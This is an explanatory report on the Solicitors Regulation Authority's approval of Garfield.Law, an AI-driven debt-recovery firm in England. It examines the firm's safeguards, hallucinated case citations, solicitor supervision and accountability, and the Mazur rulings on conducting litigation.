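# The Solicitors Regulation Authority's approval of Garfield.Law: its reasons and safeguards

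## The approval, the SRA's reasons and the legal force of the safeguards

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorises and disciplines solicitors and law firms in England and Wales. On 6 May 2025 it announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law Ltd ("Garfield"), a small debt-recovery firm that uses an AI system to produce its letters and court papers. In its news release, *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*, the SRA called Garfield the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised to provide regulated legal services. It also listed several protections for clients: the client approves every step, the system cannot propose case law, named solicitors are accountable for the output, the firm is insured, and its work is supervised. The value of these protections depends partly on whether Garfield is obliged to keep them.

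English law lets anyone do most legal work. A person with no qualification may write a letter demanding payment, or advise on a contract for a fee. But only authorised or exempt persons may carry on the *reserved legal activities*. The important one for a debt-recovery business is the conduct of litigation, which means taking formal steps in court proceedings, such as issuing a claim.

Garfield is authorised as a *licensed body*, also called an alternative business structure, which is a law firm that may have owners or managers who are not lawyers. According to the *Legal Services Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007), a body can seek such a licence if at least one of its managers is not an authorised person. The SRA's rules also require at least one manager to be an authorised person.

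The firm works in the small claims process, the county court's simplest procedure, which handles most money claims of up to £10,000. The winner recovers only small fixed costs from the loser, so a solicitor who charges by the hour can easily cost more than the debt.

### The firm and the date of its approval

Philip Young started Garfield with Daniel Long, who was then working on a PhD in quantum physics. Young is a commercial litigator who qualified in 1999 and co-founded the City firm Cooke, Young & Keidan. He told the Law Gazette that the idea came from a self-employed relative's trouble collecting small debts. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the relative was his brother-in-law Andy King, a plumber, who usually wrote such debts off because going to court cost too much and took too long.

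Garfield charges £2 for a "polite chaser" and £7.50 for a letter before action, the formal warning sent before a claim. Once it issues a claim, it takes the fixed costs that the court rules allow. At launch its users ranged from sole traders to large corporations, and law firms could offer the service under their own brand.

The Garfield system combines a large language model with an expert system. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, generates text from patterns learned in training. An expert system applies rules that people have written in advance, and Garfield's are modelled on the Civil Procedure Rules that govern court claims. Young told Thomas (2026), in the International Bar Association article *Future of law*, that the rule-based part has overall control, and he credits this with a dramatic cut in hallucinations (false material that an AI system presents as fact).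 He treats most of the remaining detail as a trade secret, according to Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a given letter each part produces.

Young said the SRA took about eight months over the application, a process he described as a "grilling". The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists the licence as granted and effective on 14 March 2025. The announcement came more than seven weeks later, on 6 May, the date the law firm Dechert gives when citing the news release. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, on Garfield's first trial win, dates the approval to June 2025 at the top of the page and to May further down. May is correct for the announcement, but the licence already allowed Garfield to issue claims in mid-March.

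### From "the rules can be met" to "protections are not diluted"

The SRA gave its reasons in the release, partly in its own words and partly in those of Paul Philip, then its chief executive. Set out as an argument, they run roughly as follows:

1. Many people and small businesses struggle to get legal help.
2. AI-driven services could be better, quicker and cheaper.
3. The risks of an AI-driven law firm are novel.
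4. An AI service can nevertheless meet the SRA's existing rules.
5. Approval is therefore justified, provided that it does not dilute the protection of consumers.

The points about access are relevant to the legal test as well as to the publicity. The SRA may not authorise a firm if doing so would be incompatible with the regulatory objectives in section 1 of the Legal Services Act 2007, which include improving access to justice and promoting competition. But the benefits are forecasts. A £2 letter is plainly cheap, but the SRA gave no evidence in the release that such services would be better, and wrote only that they *could* be.

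The SRA's reasoning is weak where it moves from rules that an AI service can meet to protections that stay undiluted. Part of the problem is that the rules require the SRA to satisfy itself that an applicant *will* comply, whereas its release said that its rules "can be met by an AI service". That may just be loose drafting, but the possibility of compliance is a low bar, because the rules bind people and companies, not software. Crispin Passmore, who once led the SRA's regulatory reform programme, made this point in Legal IT Insider's *Comment*, arguing that AI has no legal personality, that clients contract with entities that do, and that the SRA has no power under current legislation to authorise AI to give legal advice. On his view, the SRA licensed a law firm that uses a clever tool. If so, it follows almost automatically that an "AI service" can meet the rules, and this is little evidence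 of how well its clients will fare.

A firm can also comply with every rule while its clients get less protection than before. For example, Rule 9.4 of the SRA's Authorisation of Firms Rules requires a firm to have at least one person supervising its work who is a lawyer with three years' practice, but it sets no ratio of supervisors to cases. That hardly matters in a conventional firm, where people write the letters and so somebody reads each one whether or not a rule requires it. Software can write letters without anyone reading them, so one solicitor could supervise ten thousand claims and still satisfy the rule. Whether clients would be worse off depends on how the system's error rate compares with that of a busy junior, and the SRA gave no figure for either.

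The SRA seems to have seen the gap, because it asked how Garfield checks quality and what it does about hallucinations. It also reported two design features that its general rules do not spell out, client approval and the bar on case law. These features make the SRA's conclusion reasonable for a narrow service dealing in small sums. Without them, the conclusion would rest on applying rules written with human lawyers in mind to risks that the SRA itself called novel. The Law Society of England and Wales, the solicitors' professional body, took a similar view. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, welcomed the approval as a milestone and called safeguards essential, as quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025).

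Whether protections are "diluted" depends on what they are compared with. The plumber who writes off his invoices has no legal protection to dilute, and he would not get the SRA's protections from an unregulated provider. Rose (2026), in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*, reported that the UK government had singled out four companies for using AI to widen access to justice. Three of them (the divorce service amicable, the employment law service Valla and the legal assistant Contend) were unregulated, though amicable was setting up a regulated firm. Garfield could also have sold its chasing letters without being regulated, since nobody needs a licence to send one. Authorisation therefore adds protection compared with an unregulated provider or no help at all. It is much less certain that Garfield's clients are as well protected as a high-street solicitor's. That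 second comparison is the natural reading of the SRA's phrase, because the protections at issue are those that clients of regulated firms already have.

### Other countries

Thomas found no other jurisdiction that had followed the SRA in authorising firms of this kind. India bars non-lawyers from owning law firms. Utah and Arizona have opened their markets to new types of legal provider, including technology-based ones. Some Canadian provinces run "sandboxes", in which providers test new services under controlled conditions. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox for AI systems in general.

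Some of this contrast has little to do with AI. India would not allow a firm like Garfield to have a physicist among its owners, whatever software it used, whereas England had licensed firms with non-lawyer owners for more than a decade. The contrast with the sandboxes is more telling, because the SRA put Garfield through its ordinary licensing process and gave it an ordinary licence with no trial period. It did the same with LawFairy, an immigration-law firm that it authorised in February 2026 according to Thomas, or in 2025 according to Rose. An SRA spokesperson told Thomas that LawFairy "was authorised in the same way we authorise any law firm we regulate".

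Daniel Lundqvist, an officer of the International Bar Association's technology law committee, told Thomas that the SRA permits AI-led delivery only in "narrow, standardised areas of law". That fairly describes the firms approved by then, but Garfield's licence does not support it as a statement of a legal limit. The licence covers five reserved activities, including probate and speaking for clients in court, and nothing in its text confines the firm to small debts.

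Philip predicted that Garfield would be the first of many, and others have followed. Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) covers the launch of Conclusive Legal, which sells fixed-price litigation and calls itself "human first". *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that the co-founder of a European firm plans to apply for an English licence in 2027. AI agents do most of that firm's preparatory work.

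### Are the safeguards licence conditions?

The table lists the protections the SRA named in May 2025. The right-hand column shows what the SRA asks of every firm and what is particular to Garfield.

| Safeguard | The SRA's wording | Duty on every SRA firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Client approval | Garfield "will only take a step where the client has approved it" | Not step by step |
| Case law | The system "will not be able to propose relevant case law" | No |
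| Accountable solicitors | Named solicitors "will still ultimately be accountable" | Yes |
| Insurance | "a minimum level of insurance" | Yes |
| Quality checks, confidentiality, conflicts of interest | The SRA "sought reassurance" about the firm's processes | Yes, in general terms |
| Supervision and monitoring | "greater oversight of claims in the initial launch phase" | Supervision yes, launch oversight no |

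The requirements for insurance and solicitors' accountability bind Garfield because they apply to every firm the SRA regulates. It is unclear whether the safeguards specific to Garfield are also legally binding, especially client approval and the bar on case law.

Published accounts differ on whether the safeguards are conditions of the approval. The Law Gazette reported that, by the SRA's own account, it "made several conditions", namely that the system must not propose case law and must not be autonomous. The SRA's release does not use the word "condition". It says the SRA "checked" how the firm was managing the risk of hallucinations, and it describes what the system "will not be able to" do, which is a description of software rather than a duty. The Law Gazette may have had more information from the SRA than the release contains, or it may have paraphrased the release in stronger words.

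Rule 2.2 of the SRA Authorisation of Firms Rules requires the SRA to refuse an application unless it is satisfied that the firm's managers, owners and governance are suitable, that the firm will comply with the SRA's requirements, and that authorisation is neither against the public interest nor incompatible with the regulatory objectives. Refusal is rare, according to the SRA's guidance for applicants, *How we make our decision to authorise a firm*. The SRA refuses only where no condition could deal with the risk it has found. Otherwise it authorises the firm, with or without conditions.

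Rule 3.1 lets the SRA impose a condition when it grants an authorisation or at any later time, if it considers this appropriate in the public interest. It must also have one of the grounds in rule 3.2:

- the firm, or someone in it, is unsuitable for certain activities or business arrangements;
- the firm, or someone in it, is putting clients, third parties or the public at risk, or is likely to;
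- the firm, or someone in it, will not comply with the SRA's requirements, or needs monitoring;
- the firm, or someone in it, should take specified steps that would further the regulatory objectives.

Under rule 3.3, a condition may require particular steps, restrict activities or roles, or forbid a step without the SRA's approval. In the guidance's example, a solicitor opens a new firm while the SRA is still investigating money missing from her old one. The SRA authorises the new firm on condition that it reports on its client account every quarter.

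Rule 3.3 would easily cover both a ban on proposing case law and a requirement of client approval, so the SRA could have made either one a condition of Garfield's licence.

The register suggests that it did not. Garfield's entry contains three terms. One applies the general conditions for all licensed bodies, another applies any obligation imposed under the SRA's licensing rules or by statute, and the last permits certain financial services work connected with the firm's legal work. None mentions AI. The SRA's entry for Seagray Legal Services, a firm it licensed in October 2024, has the same three terms word for word. This boilerplate still cites authorisation rules from the former SRA Handbook, which the present Standards and Regulations replaced in November 2019, according to a note on the SRA's archived copy (SRA, 2018).

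If Garfield's authorisation had a special condition, it would probably appear on the firm's register page. The SRA Roll, Registers and Publication Regulations require the register to include "any current condition" on a firm's authorisation. Legal Futures' *SRA imposes conditions on PwC's new ABS licence* reported that the SRA attached two conditions to the accountancy firm's new licence when PwC absorbed its separate law firm in 2016. PwC's lawyers were not to act where there was a conflict of interest, even in work outside SRA regulation, unless the client gave informed consent and suitable safeguards were possible. PwC also had to tell the SRA if it lost its regulation by the accountants' institute or faced proceedings from any regulator. Both conditions appear in PwC's register entry under "additional conditions", on a page laid out like Garfield's.

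Requirements that the SRA imposed on a firm can be missing from its entry for that firm years later, which is a reason for caution. In 2014 the SRA licensed PwC's law firm and a legal arm of the insurer Direct Line, and Legal Futures' *SRA imposes conditions on PwC and Direct Line’s ABS licences* described "a host of conditions". PwC had to keep separate files on joint work and tell clients who regulated which part. Direct Line's law firm had to have branding distinct from the insurer's. Most of these requirements were attached to waivers, which allowed the firms to depart from a rule that then restricted law firms' links with unregulated legal businesses. None of the requirements now appears in the SRA's entries for the Direct Line firm and PwC's former law firm, though both entries show a different waiver.

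The absence of conditions from Garfield's register entry is decent evidence, but not proof, that the SRA imposed none. The SRA might have imposed a condition and later lifted it. It may also withhold register information when it considers that to be in the public interest. Or it may hold written assurances from Garfield that were never made conditions, which would fit the phrase "sought reassurance" and explain why a journalist spoke of conditions. This last possibility is the most likely, given the SRA's choice of verbs and how readily it published PwC's conditions.

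According to the guidance, the SRA authorises a firm unconditionally only when nothing suggests a risk that conditions need to manage. If Garfield's licence is unconditional, the SRA judged that the risks were novel but that none of them called for a condition. These judgments are compatible if the SRA thought the system's design had already dealt with the risks, though Garfield controls that design.

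If the bar on proposing case law is a licence condition, Garfield would breach it by updating the system to propose cases in the written arguments it drafts for trial, even if every case was real and relevant. Under rule 4.3, the SRA can suspend or revoke an authorisation for breach of an obligation under its regulatory arrangements. To avoid a breach, Garfield would have to ask the SRA to vary the condition before making the update.

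If the bar is only an assurance, the update alone would probably breach nothing, so the SRA would need another route. It may revoke an authorisation granted on misleading or inaccurate information, but that ground suits a statement that was false when Garfield made it and hardly covers an honest plan that changed a year later. It may also revoke if the grounds for refusal in rule 2.2 now apply, for instance because it no longer believes that the firm will comply, or for any other reason it considers in the public interest. That last ground is very wide, but the SRA would have to defend using it. Revocation on any of these grounds requires at least 28 days' notice and a chance for the firm to respond. The SRA could also point to its general expectations of solicitors who use AI, on which it had issued a warning note by August 2026 (Cox, 2026, *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’*). It is more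 likely than any of these that the SRA would use rule 3.1 to impose the missing condition at that point.

The SRA can respond whether a safeguard is a condition or an assurance. If it is a condition, Garfield needs permission before it changes the system. If it is an assurance, the SRA has to learn of the change, from the firm or through its own monitoring, and then decide to act. In the meantime, documents from the changed system go out to debtors and courts. Either way, Garfield must keep its insurance and its solicitors must remain accountable, because the rules for every firm the SRA regulates require both.

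## Client approval of each step and the bar on proposing case law

When the SRA called Garfield "not autonomous", it meant that the system takes a step only where the client has approved it. This is a narrow use of the word, because only outward acts, such as sending a letter or filing a claim, have to wait for the client. The system reads and interprets the documents, chooses which options to offer and writes the letters before the client approves anything. Daniel Long, Garfield's lead architect, said in the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, a podcast interview from August 2025, that many language models run in parallel to work out how a user's instructions should change each part of a claim.

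### One invoice from upload to trial

Suppose Maya, a self-employed electrician, rewired an office for a small building company two years ago, and the company never paid her £4,000 invoice. Philip Young has described how the system would handle such a debt in several interviews, including on The Geek in Review and in *Introducing Garfield AI* on his own podcast, Litigating AI. Maya first has to pass the identity and money-laundering checks that law firms must make.

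| Stage | What the system does | What Maya approves |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Reads the invoice and any written contract, then shows her what it has understood | The facts, which she can correct |
| Checks | Tests the £10,000 limit, the time limit for suing and whether the contract sends disputes to arbitration; works out interest; uses the company register to give a view on the debtor's solvency | Whether to go on |
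| First letter | Drafts a polite chaser or a letter before action | Which letter to send, the facts in it and how it goes out |
| Debtor's reply | Asks her for anything it needs to assess the company's reasons, then drafts an answer | The answer |
| Claim | Drafts the claim form and the particulars (what she claims and why), and files them electronically | The documents, which she also pays for |
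| Debtor's response to the claim | If there is none, prepares a request for default judgment, which needs no hearing; if the company admits the debt, helps with any request for time; if it defends, helps her respond and attend a compulsory telephone mediation | Each request or response, and any settlement |
| Hearing | Prepares the trial bundle (the judge's file of documents), a skeleton argument (a written outline of her case) and a note on how to behave in court | The documents |

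Young estimates that debtors defend about 2 to 5% of cases. Maya will therefore probably approve a letter or two, and perhaps a claim form, and never reach the step in the last row of the table.

### Consent and review

Approval gives Maya control over what happens in her name. Suing a customer can end a business relationship, and only she can decide whether £4,000 is worth that. The safeguard works well as a form of consent, but how well it checks the quality of the work depends on what has gone wrong.

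Maya can spot a sum of £400 that should be £4,000, a wrong date or the wrong company name. Young defends the safeguard for this reason. He told the American Arbitration Association that the facts come from the client and the arguments from the lawyer, so "you always need the client to check the facts", and that his old firm also ran its drafts past clients. But he said in the same interview that a draft in an ordinary firm goes from a junior lawyer to a senior one and then to a partner. Lawyers have therefore dealt with the law before the client sees the draft. The legal quality of Garfield's draft depends more on whether a solicitor has read it than on whether Maya has approved it.

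Suppose the company asked for extra sockets halfway through the job and nobody agreed a price. Maya's claim for the sockets is then for a reasonable sum rather than an agreed one, but a draft that gets this wrong will still look sensible to her. She is also unlikely to notice a missed procedural rule. If her customer were an individual, the court's protocol for debt claims would allow 30 days to answer the letter before action, but a letter allowing only 14 would look just as official.

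Garfield's coded rules should prevent many procedural mistakes of this sort. Long said that ordinary program code, not a language model's judgement, tests whether a claim meets the fixed conditions. But the code relies on information that the language models extract. The time limit is six years for an ordinary contract and twelve for a deed, a contract signed with particular formalities. If a model misclassifies Maya's contract as a deed, the code will apply the wrong limit even though the programmers wrote the rule correctly. Maya might not catch the error, because she can confirm the date of the invoice but may not know what a deed is.

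Sometimes the mistake will be the client's own. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) says the most worrying outcome for people without lawyers, and probably the most likely, is that a model accepts a user's mistaken legal premises and builds on them. This is a prediction that the paper does not measure, but client approval cannot catch such an error. If Maya wrongly believes that she may add a £500 collection fee, she will approve a letter that demands one.

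Young's favourite example on his podcast is a user who recovered about £7,000 after spending four minutes on the platform. Four minutes is enough to read a short letter. But other customers now put every invoice on to Garfield once it is overdue by a set period, and people who approve letters in bulk probably stop reading them closely.

Client approval is a much better check on quality when the user is a law firm, as a sizeable share of Garfield's users are, because a solicitor can recognise the wrong cause of action in a draft. However, law firms are also the users who least need this check.

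### Hallucination and false citations

Language models hallucinate because they write likely text, and likely text can be false. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, draws on earlier research to explain that the problem persists because the usual tests reward a lucky guess and give no credit for admitting doubt. Case citations are especially prone to this error because their fixed form (two names, a year, a court and a number) is easy to imitate, while their accuracy depends on a record that the model may not have consulted. Judges and opponents also rely on citations as statements of what the law is.

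The best-known English example is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), decided a month after the SRA announced Garfield's approval. A trainee barrister's written grounds in a homelessness case cited five cases that do not exist. One carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's wasted costs, and required referrals to their regulators. The High Court then found grounds for contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to start them, partly because she was so junior. It did not establish where the fake cases came from. She denied using AI tools to prepare the grounds, but accepted that she might have picked up AI-written search summaries without realising.

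In a second case that the court heard alongside *Ayinde*, a claimant and his solicitor put forward 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that do not exist. The client had done the research, partly with public AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked it. The court held that a lawyer may not rely on a lay client for the accuracy of citations. So if the Garfield system did propose cases, Maya's approval of them would not excuse the firm's solicitors from checking them.

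Large firms have the same problem. Pinsent Masons referred itself to the SRA in 2026 after misleading the High Court by relying on AI search results, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*.

The evidence on how often current systems produce false citations is patchy. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. These figures cover only invented cases and mismatched names, not real cases cited for the wrong point. The models were general chatbots working on American law, and the newest is already a year old.

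Demir's experiment, from October 2026, tested whether AI models misstate what cases support. Models had to identify what an American court had cited a case for, and in 1,670 questions the only correct answer was "none of these". Six generative models chose a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most were cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest systems may well do better. Demir also cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, a real authority was cited for something it does not support. The growth in matters partly reflects wider use of AI, so it does not give an error rate.

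Other results are more favourable to AI. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that AI tools matched or beat lawyers for accuracy in a test of legal research. Critics of legal AI still often quote *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), which found that specialist research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls that study outdated, and figures for 2024 products are indeed weak evidence about 2026 products. There seems to be no good public figure for current commercial tools, and none for Garfield.

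The bar on case law makes sense despite this uncertainty. Few small debt claims depend on precedent, so Garfield loses little by leaving cases out. Automatic checking would offer weaker protection. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs, their best checking system found 84% of them and did worst on wrong page references. Demir accepted one model's answer only when a second model agreed, which cut the share of questions with wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%. That is a large improvement, but a court would not tolerate the errors that remain.

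### What the bar does not cover

The SRA's wording covers only proposing relevant case law, not statutes, facts, contracts or procedure. The grounds in *Ayinde* also misstated a statute. They stated that the Housing Act *requires* a council to house an applicant while it reviews a decision, but the Act says only that it "may". A ban on citing cases would not have prevented that error.

The system could make many similar mistakes in a debt claim. It might claim the commercial rate of late-payment interest from a homeowner, which applies only between businesses. It might misread a payment term, or write that the company's director promised to pay when nobody had told it that. It is also unclear whether "proposing" a case includes responding to one that the debtor has raised.

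Garfield relies on its expert system and the client's review of the facts to deal with these errors. Young told the American Arbitration Association that the SRA would consider performance at the level of a reasonably competent human "more than good enough". If he is right, the SRA accepted that the system would make some mistakes, as people do.

### Skeleton arguments without cases

Garfield drafts skeleton arguments, which lawyers normally use to tell the judge which cases support their side. Solicitors must also tell the court about cases and statutes they know of that are likely to materially affect the outcome. It isn't obvious how a firm can do both with a system that cannot propose case law.

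Suppose Maya's terms add £50 for every week of delay, and the company replies that this is an unenforceable penalty. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *ParkingEye v Beavis*. A skeleton argument without it lacks the authority that would most help the judge on that point.

The omission is a breach only if the solicitor knows of the case. A Garfield solicitor who reads the file and recognises the penalty point would have to raise the case, but one who never opens the file may not realise there is anything to raise. The bar therefore removes the risk of citing a false authority, but a real one may still be missed, and this becomes more likely as solicitors read fewer files.

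Young partly answers this by saying that small debt cases are heavy on facts and mostly a matter of process, so a skeleton argument can usually just set out the agreement, the work, the invoice and the failure to pay. He also told The Geek in Review that the SRA considered whether the product affected solicitors' duties to the court, which led to a discussion about responsibility and accountability. He does not appear to have explained publicly who adds the case law when a claim needs it. A barrister can add it, and Garfield instructed one for its 2026 trial in Wandsworth. If Maya goes to the hearing alone, she depends on the judge knowing *ParkingEye*, which in practice a judge almost certainly will.

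### Does Garfield advise on the merits?

Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reported that Garfield's website ruled out legal advice on the merits of a claim, meaning its chances of success in law and on the evidence. Yet Legal Futures reported that the system "advises" users "whether they have a claim". When a Law Gazette journalist tried the service in 2026, its chat replied that it could not act as a lawyer or give legal advice, and that anyone who wanted advice should instruct a solicitor. This is an odd answer from a law firm's own system, but the journalist was asking it joke interview questions rather than seeking help with a debt.

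The founders' descriptions suggest how the two reports fit together. The system looks for features that would rule out a small claim, such as a debt over £10,000, an expired time limit or an arbitration clause. If it finds none, the user has a claim in the sense that nothing obvious rules it out. The advice the firm declines to give seems to be about a separate question, whether a judge would believe Maya's version of events.

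The line is hard to maintain. Telling Maya that her debt is out of time is legal advice in any ordinary sense. If the company says that her wiring was faulty, the system assesses the company's reasons and drafts a reply, which is difficult to do without some view of whether those reasons are good. If Maya never hears that view, she has to decide without the advice she would most want from a solicitor whether to pay court fees and go to a hearing. She can still approve the next step, but her consent is poorly informed.

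### LawFairy's fixed rules

LawFairy, the SRA-authorised immigration firm, gives generative AI a smaller role, using it to support the interface but not to decide legal conclusions. Its founder, Raj Panasar, has written immigration law into fixed decision paths. The same facts always produce the same result, and a lawyer can trace the rules behind it, according to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*. For £149 a user learns which of more than 70 immigration and nationality routes fits their case, and can then pay an outside solicitor for advice.

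LawFairy was almost certainly authorised in February 2026, although 2025 has also been reported. LawFairy (2026) announced the authorisation on 24 February, and the Law Gazette reported that the SRA had granted it that month. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) repeats the 2025 date, but that looks like a mistake, because Legal Futures' original report places Garfield's approval in the year before LawFairy's.

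Panasar calls AI that produces statistically likely answers "fundamentally unsuitable" for regulated legal work, arguing that a legal outcome is either right or wrong. That reasoning is plausible for visa eligibility, which depends largely on set criteria. It does not suit a dispute over what Maya and the builder agreed on site, because no programmer can settle that in advance.

He also says that the system needs no ongoing supervision, because he and immigration lawyers have tested it thousands of times. This goes too far, because although fixed rules prevent random invention, a coding mistake would give the same wrong answer to every client with the same facts until somebody noticed. Rose's account of the firm's first completed consumer case shows the value of a second review. The client came to LawFairy after discovering that his adviser had used the wrong visa category. LawFairy's assessment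 identified the right route, and the solicitor who took over then found further unresolved issues. Garfield does not routinely hand clients over to an outside lawyer in this way before the hearing.

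## Responsible solicitors and compulsory insurance

The SRA wrote in its news release on Garfield's approval that, under its rules, named solicitors would be "responsible for all the system outputs and for anything that goes wrong". This is broadly right about the outputs, but "anything that goes wrong" is an overstatement if it means that every error puts a solicitor in breach.

### The rules on accountability

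Under the SRA's code of conduct for individuals, a solicitor who supervises or manages others remains accountable for their work and must supervise it effectively. A separate code for firms keeps a firm accountable when it works through managers, employees or contractors, and requires an effective system for supervising clients' matters. Every firm must have a supervisor with three years' practice, who can be hired from outside rather than employed. Garfield does not need to do this because Young qualified in 1999.

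These duties concern work done through "others", a word that ordinarily means people. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice dated 17 August, leaves solicitors little room to argue that the duties therefore exclude software. The SRA wrote that AI has no separate legal personality and that solicitors who use it remain accountable for their work "regardless of how that work has been prepared". On this reasoning, a letter from the Garfield system is the firm's own work, not work that Young delegated to somebody else, and the ordinary duty to provide a competent service applies to it directly. The SRA added that a lawyer who puts false citations before a court cannot rely on the AI's output as a defence.

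The notice interprets existing duties, but a solicitor who ignores it risks disciplinary action. Ian Jeffery of the Law Society had made the same point in response to Garfield's approval in May 2025, saying that solicitors "are still accountable to their clients regardless of the technology used", according to the Law Society of Ireland.

With the notice, the SRA disclosed that it had received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*. The issues under investigation included inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality, and the Law Gazette reported that some investigations were continuing. The reports are not findings of misuse, and they include only problems that somebody noticed and passed on, so they are weak evidence of how often AI goes wrong in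 legal work.

The SRA concentrates its enforcement on serious breaches, and its guidance for firms, *Effective supervision*, accepts that negligence is not always proof of a failure in supervision. If one Garfield letter carried the wrong date, the firm would have to correct it, but Young would be unlikely to face a tribunal. He might face one if hundreds of letters carried the same wrong date because nobody had looked at them.

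### One person in both compliance roles

Every firm must also have two SRA-approved compliance officers, one for legal practice and one for finance and administration. The officer for legal practice must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the firm follows the rules, including those on supervision. The SRA register lists Young in both posts at Garfield, under the titles "head of legal practice" and "head of finance and administration".

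Young was also the solicitor overseeing the system's documents in autumn 2025, so he was responsible for checking that his own supervision was good enough. The rules allow this, and it is understandable in a very small firm, but the register lists nobody else responsible for noticing if his supervision slipped.

The SRA has since decided that such arrangements are too risky in larger firms. Under a new rule, which Armstrong sets out in *Strengthening effective oversight*, a manager or owner who can "unilaterally" make significant management decisions cannot be a compliance officer in a firm with a turnover above £600,000 or more than £2 million of client money, with limited exemptions. The SRA will phase in the rule from early 2027, giving smaller firms longer to comply. It added the word "unilaterally" after the owners of small firms objected. The Law Gazette reported that one of them, Jade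 Gani of Circe Law, had warned that some firms would have to close.

The rule may well not affect Garfield yet. The firm does not appear to have published its turnover, but to reach £600,000 it would have to sell 80,000 letters before action at £7.50 each, or 6,000 sets of claim documents at the £100 plus VAT it charged in a television test in 2025. To reach the other threshold, it would have to hold the proceeds of 200 debts of the maximum size at once.

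If the firm grows past either threshold, Young could keep both posts by sharing the big decisions with Long. If Young can still take those decisions alone, Long could perhaps take over the finance role, but Garfield would need to find another authorised lawyer to be the officer for legal practice, because the SRA requires one in that post.

### *Mazur* and Young's argument about software

In September 2025 the High Court held in *Mazur* that an unauthorised person may support a solicitor in conducting litigation but commits a crime by conducting it, even under the solicitor's supervision. Solicitors had long let experienced clerks issue simple debt claims, and the ruling put that practice in doubt, alarming firms that handle routine claims in bulk. If a trained clerk could not issue a claim, it was also unclear whether Garfield's software could.

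Young replied on Garfield's website that the ruling made no difference to the firm. He wrote that the software "is not a person within the meaning of the Legal Services Act", so it cannot conduct litigation in the statutory sense. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports this argument and his assurance that a qualified solicitor checked each document before it went out. He told the publication that he would recruit more solicitors if there were too many documents for him to handle.

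Young is right that software cannot commit the offence. However, under the SRA's rules a firm may carry on a reserved activity only "through a person who is entitled to do so". When Garfield issues a claim for Maya, the electrician with the unpaid invoice, it must act through such a person. The software cannot be that person, for the reason Young gives, and if nobody else is, Garfield has broken the rule. Young's argument alone therefore does not show that the firm complies with the SRA's rules.

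One possible answer is that Maya conducts the case herself, since people may conduct their own litigation. The High Court's *Craig Baxter v Sarah Doble & Anor* (2023) makes that difficult. Sarah Doble, who was not authorised to conduct litigation, ran a business helping landlords to recover their property. For one landlord she drafted the claim, posted it to the court and paid the court fee from her company's account with money he had provided. He checked and approved the documents, and she did not sign them for him. The judge still found that she and her company had conducted the litigation, and said it would be "wholly artificial" to treat the landlord as having done so. (She had a defence, because she could not reasonably have known that she was breaking the law.)

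Maya's approvals are much like the landlord's, so they are unlikely to make her the person conducting the case. That person has to be a solicitor, which in practice means Young. Garfield's position therefore depends on Young's control of the work, not on the software's legal status.

### The appeal and the new supervision guidance

On 31 March, the Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026) reversed the ruling. Sir Colin Birss, who gave the main judgment, divided the statutory phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation" in two. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim, and to "carry on" those tasks means to direct, control and be responsible for them. An unauthorised employee can perform any of the tasks for a solicitor who keeps that responsibility, because the solicitor is the one carrying on the litigation.

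The SRA had helped to create the problem, since the High Court judge had accepted the strict view of the law put forward by the SRA and the Law Society. On appeal, the Law Society first argued that a solicitor must approve the documents before each claim begins. The SRA proposed an exception for work such as simple debt claims, where rigorous controls could replace approval of every document, and the Law Society then adopted it. The court held that the Act required less prior approval than even this revised position did. It said that regular meetings and sampling cases may be enough in routine work, and left the details to the regulators.

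This helps Garfield more than Young's own argument did. If the test is who directs the work and answers for it, Young can be the person carrying on the litigation whether or not the software is a person, and the Act does not require him to read every claim form. But the court was dealing with people who work for solicitors. A clerk can explain at a meeting why she took a step, and may notice unprompted that a case is odd. Applying the same test to software is reasonable, but the judgment does not settle how much control is enough when software does the work instead of a clerk.

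The SRA published revised supervision guidance on 12 June 2026, expanding it from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. A solicitor can now show control either by giving instructions on each matter or by setting a standard process that sends unusual issues to the supervisor. For low-risk, standardised work, the supervisor may need to see only a small sample, provided it includes work that nobody referred to the supervisor. The rules coded into Garfield's expert system could count as a standard process if Young controls them and unusual cases reach him.

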